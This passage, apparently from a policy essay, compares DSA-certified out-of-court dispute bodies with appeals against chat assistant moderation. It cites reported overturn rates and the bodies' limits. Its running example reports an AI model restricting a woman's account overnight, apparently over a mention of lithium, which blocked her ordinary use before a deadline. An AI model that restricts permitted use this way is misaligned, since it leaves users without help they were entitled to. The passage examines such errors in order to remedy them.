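The outside bodies created by the Digital Services Act are a better answer to the critics. National regulators certify them, and users choose which one to approach. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that helps to supervise ChatGPT, explains in *How can I dispute a platform decision?* that these bodies are free or nearly free for users, who can still go to court at any time. X's *Digital Services Act* tells European users that they can dispute a suspension before any certified body, whereas OpenAI's pages on moderation and on the DSA direct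 them only to OpenAI.

The European Commission reported that these bodies overturned 52% of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the disputes they closed in the first half of 2025. People tend to complain when they have a good case, so the figure does not mean that half of all moderation is wrong. But it does suggest that the bodies do more than repeat the platform's view, as they must for an appeal to be worthwhile.

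These bodies also have weaknesses. They cannot make binding decisions, and the company only has to engage with them in good faith. Users choose the body and companies pay most of the fees, so a body has a financial reason to attract users by siding with them. The bodies normally have up to 90 days to decide, but the woman's deadline is Friday.

An outside body for chat assistants would therefore be more useful for closed accounts, stored flags and repeated mistakes than for an overnight delay. It would need clinician members and access to the provider's record of the restriction. It could order the provider to rerun a disputed conversation without the mention of lithium. If the answer changed, the provider would have to correct its model for everyone after paying for one investigation. The woman would still have had to wait for the restriction to expire at noon, because no outside body could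 have ruled before then.
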